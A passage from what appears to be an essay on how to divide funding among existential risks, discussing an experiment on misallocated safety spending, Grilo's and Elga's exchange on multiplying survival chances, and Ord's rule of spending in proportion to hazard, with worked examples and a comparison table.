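Those experiments assume *linear returns*, meaning that the last dollar lowers a risk by as much as the first. Elga and colleagues call this unrealistic. *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk* reports an experiment without that assumption. Participants played up to 100 rounds, each with a 2.5%, 5% or 10% chance of "extinction", which wiped out their bonus and barred them from earning more. In any round they could spend some of their earnings on safety, and every £0.02 halved that round's risk.

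Each £0.02 payment halves the remaining risk, so the second payment removes half as much risk as the first. Suppose a player has £2 at stake, including the bonus so far and expected earnings from the remaining rounds. At a risk of 10%, the first payment removes five percentage points, which are worth £0.10. The second is worth £0.05 and the third £0.025. A fourth would be worth only about £0.01, less than it costs, so the player should stop at three. By the same reasoning, the player should make two payments at a risk of 5% and one at 2.5%. The remaining risk is 1.25% in all three cases. A player who spends the same amount every round therefore spends too much when the risk is small and too little when it is large.

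Participants spent too much on small risks and too little on large ones, compared with the optimal strategy, which the researchers calculated by working backward from the final round. They also failed to adjust their spending properly as the sum at stake changed during the game. As a result, they went extinct more often than a player who followed the optimal strategy.

The two studies otherwise differ in almost every way. In one, people divide an imaginary budget among risks they face at once, while in the other they spend their own bonus on risks that come one after another. People were unresponsive to the size of a risk in both studies, which makes it less likely that the linear returns or the imaginary money caused this result. But losing a small bonus is very different from human extinction, and neither study shows how people would act if they believed a real danger was imminent.

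### Whether the product matters when risks are small

The tasks that Elga and colleagues set describe worlds at high risk of extinction. Their printed example has three disasters with probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, which leaves humanity a 0.0774% chance of survival before any spending. When Elga presented the paper on the EA Forum, a reader, Vasco Grilo, objected that the real chance of surviving the near future is close to 100%, and that multiplying the chances of surviving each risk then hardly matters.

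Grilo's argument takes two risks with probabilities r₁ and r₂ and lowers them by d₁ and d₂. The chance of surviving both rises by

(1 − r₂)d₁ + (1 − r₁)d₂ + d₁d₂

If neither risk is above 10%, both brackets lie between 0.9 and 1, and for small changes the last term is negligible, so the gain is roughly d₁ + d₂. Ignoring diminishing returns, Grilo would spend all the money wherever a dollar most reduces the risk of extinction.

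Elga agreed that the effect is modest when the chance of surviving each risk is above 90%, and calculated its size in two cases. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving the first risk and a 99% chance of surviving the second, a small increase in the first chance is worth 10% more than an equal increase in the second, because it is multiplied by 0.99 instead of 0.9. If the first chance is 80%, the increase is worth about 24% more.

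In the running example, taking one percentage point off AI's net probability is worth about 7% more than taking one off disease's. If money bought 8% more risk reduction against disease than against AI, the next dollar should go to disease. Nobody can estimate addressability to within 8%, so in practice Grilo is right about risks of this size. If the hazards were ten times as high, a point off AI would be worth twice as much as a point off disease, and the baseline could no longer be ignored. Anyone who shares McAleese's guess of a 50% chance that superintelligence would cause an existential catastrophe can't ignore the baseline either.

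The result also depends on which reduction the funder measures. Of the three risks A, B and C, a dollar reduces a *single* risk most if it goes to B, but the plan that did this came last. If the funder measures the fall in *total* risk instead, as Grilo proposed, the first dollar goes to A. Measuring again after each small payment leads exactly to the optimum that Elga and colleagues derived, so greedy spending is safe if the funder measures total risk and does so often.

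When all the dangers are small, the size of a danger still matters, mostly because it limits how much risk a programme can remove. No programme can cut a 0.01% risk by a whole percentage point. If a typical programme removes a tenth of the risk it targets, then in the running example it raises the chance of survival by about 0.9 percentage points if it targets AI and 0.3 if it targets disease.

### Ord's proportional rule

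In *The Precipice*, Ord instead argues that if risks are equally tractable, or nobody knows which are more tractable, the world should spend on each in proportion to its contribution to the total risk. In the running example, about $71 million of a $100 million budget would go to AI, $21 million to disease, $7 million to nuclear war and $71,000 to natural disasters.

If the risks are equally addressable and returns are linear, no money would go to disease under the rule of Elga and colleagues until spending on AI had cut AI's net probability from 9.5% to 3.0%. The rules differ this much because Ord's makes sense only if returns diminish. Suppose that each doubling of spending removes the same fraction of any source's hazard. The last dollar spent on source k then removes an amount of hazard proportional to H_k/v_k, the source's cumulative hazard divided by the money already spent on it. Total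 hazard falls the most when this ratio is the same for every source, so spending has to be proportional to hazard.

Ord credits the rule to Owen Cotton-Barratt, who conjectured it for research problems in *Areas of endeavour*, one of a series of posts. Cotton-Barratt considers what to do when we know how much good it would do to solve each problem but not how hard the problems are. He suggests working on all of them at once, with resources in proportion to the benefits, but says he saw no easy way to analyse the idea. The short argument above provides one, but it assumes that every source responds to a doubling of money in the same way.

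That assumption has some basis when nobody knows how hard a problem is. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* starts with problems whose cost is uncertain even to an order of magnitude. Suppose a solution might cost anything from $1 million to $1 billion, and the true figure is equally likely to fall within each doubling in that range. Going from $10 million to $20 million then adds ten percentage points to the chance of success, and so does going from $100 million to $200 million, so a dollar is worth ten times as much at the lower level of spending. The model assumes that the problem has a solution, and it does not suit work that repeats a known task, such as stockpiling masks, where returns are closer to linear. Finding out how to control a superintelligence, by contrast, is a research problem of very uncertain difficulty, so different parts of one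 budget may call for different rules.

The next table compares three ways of spending $100 million on AI, disease and nuclear war in the running example. In the linear column, spending the whole sum on any one source would lower its net probability by one percentage point. In the other column, the first $1 million spent on a source has no effect, and each doubling of spending after that removes a tenth of the source's original hazard. Both assumptions are invented, and the two columns are not comparable.

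| Division of the money | Gain in survival, linear returns | Gain in survival, returns per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on AI | 0.96 points | 6.0 points |
| In proportion to hazard | 0.94 points | 7.0 points |
| A third to each | 0.91 points | 6.4 points |

If returns are linear and the risks are equally addressable, how people divide the money hardly matters at these levels of risk. If returns diminish, proportional spending is best, and an equal split is better than spending everything on AI. Spreading money across risks was a mistake in the tasks set by Elga and colleagues, but the habit may work reasonably well elsewhere.

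Ord's rule does badly when some risks are known to be more tractable than others. If a dollar bought twice as much risk reduction against disease as against AI or nuclear war, and returns were linear, spending everything on disease would gain 1.8 points, compared with 1.1 from proportional spending. So better information about what money can achieve is worth paying for, but researchers have so far put much more effort into estimating the size of the risks.

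In a note, Ord suggests that the importance of a risk and its tractability may go together. One reason to think so is that it may take about the same effort to change the odds of any event by a given factor. Halving the odds lowers a risk of 50% by 17 percentage points, a risk of 98% by 2 points and a risk of 2% by 1 point, so middling risks are the best targets when each risk is considered alone. But in a model that multiplies together the chances of surviving each risk, the proportional gain in each chance is what matters. Halving the odds multiplies the chance of surviving the 50% risk by 1.33 and the chance of surviving the 98% risk by 1.96. If humanity faced both, money would be better spent on the 98% risk, even though that risk would still probably be fatal.

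Ord applies the proportional rule to the world's total spending, not to each donor's. A donor should look at what everybody else spends and use new money to bring the total closer to the ideal. If others had already given $40 million to AI, $40 million to disease and $20 million to nuclear war, a charity with $10 million should give all of it to AI.
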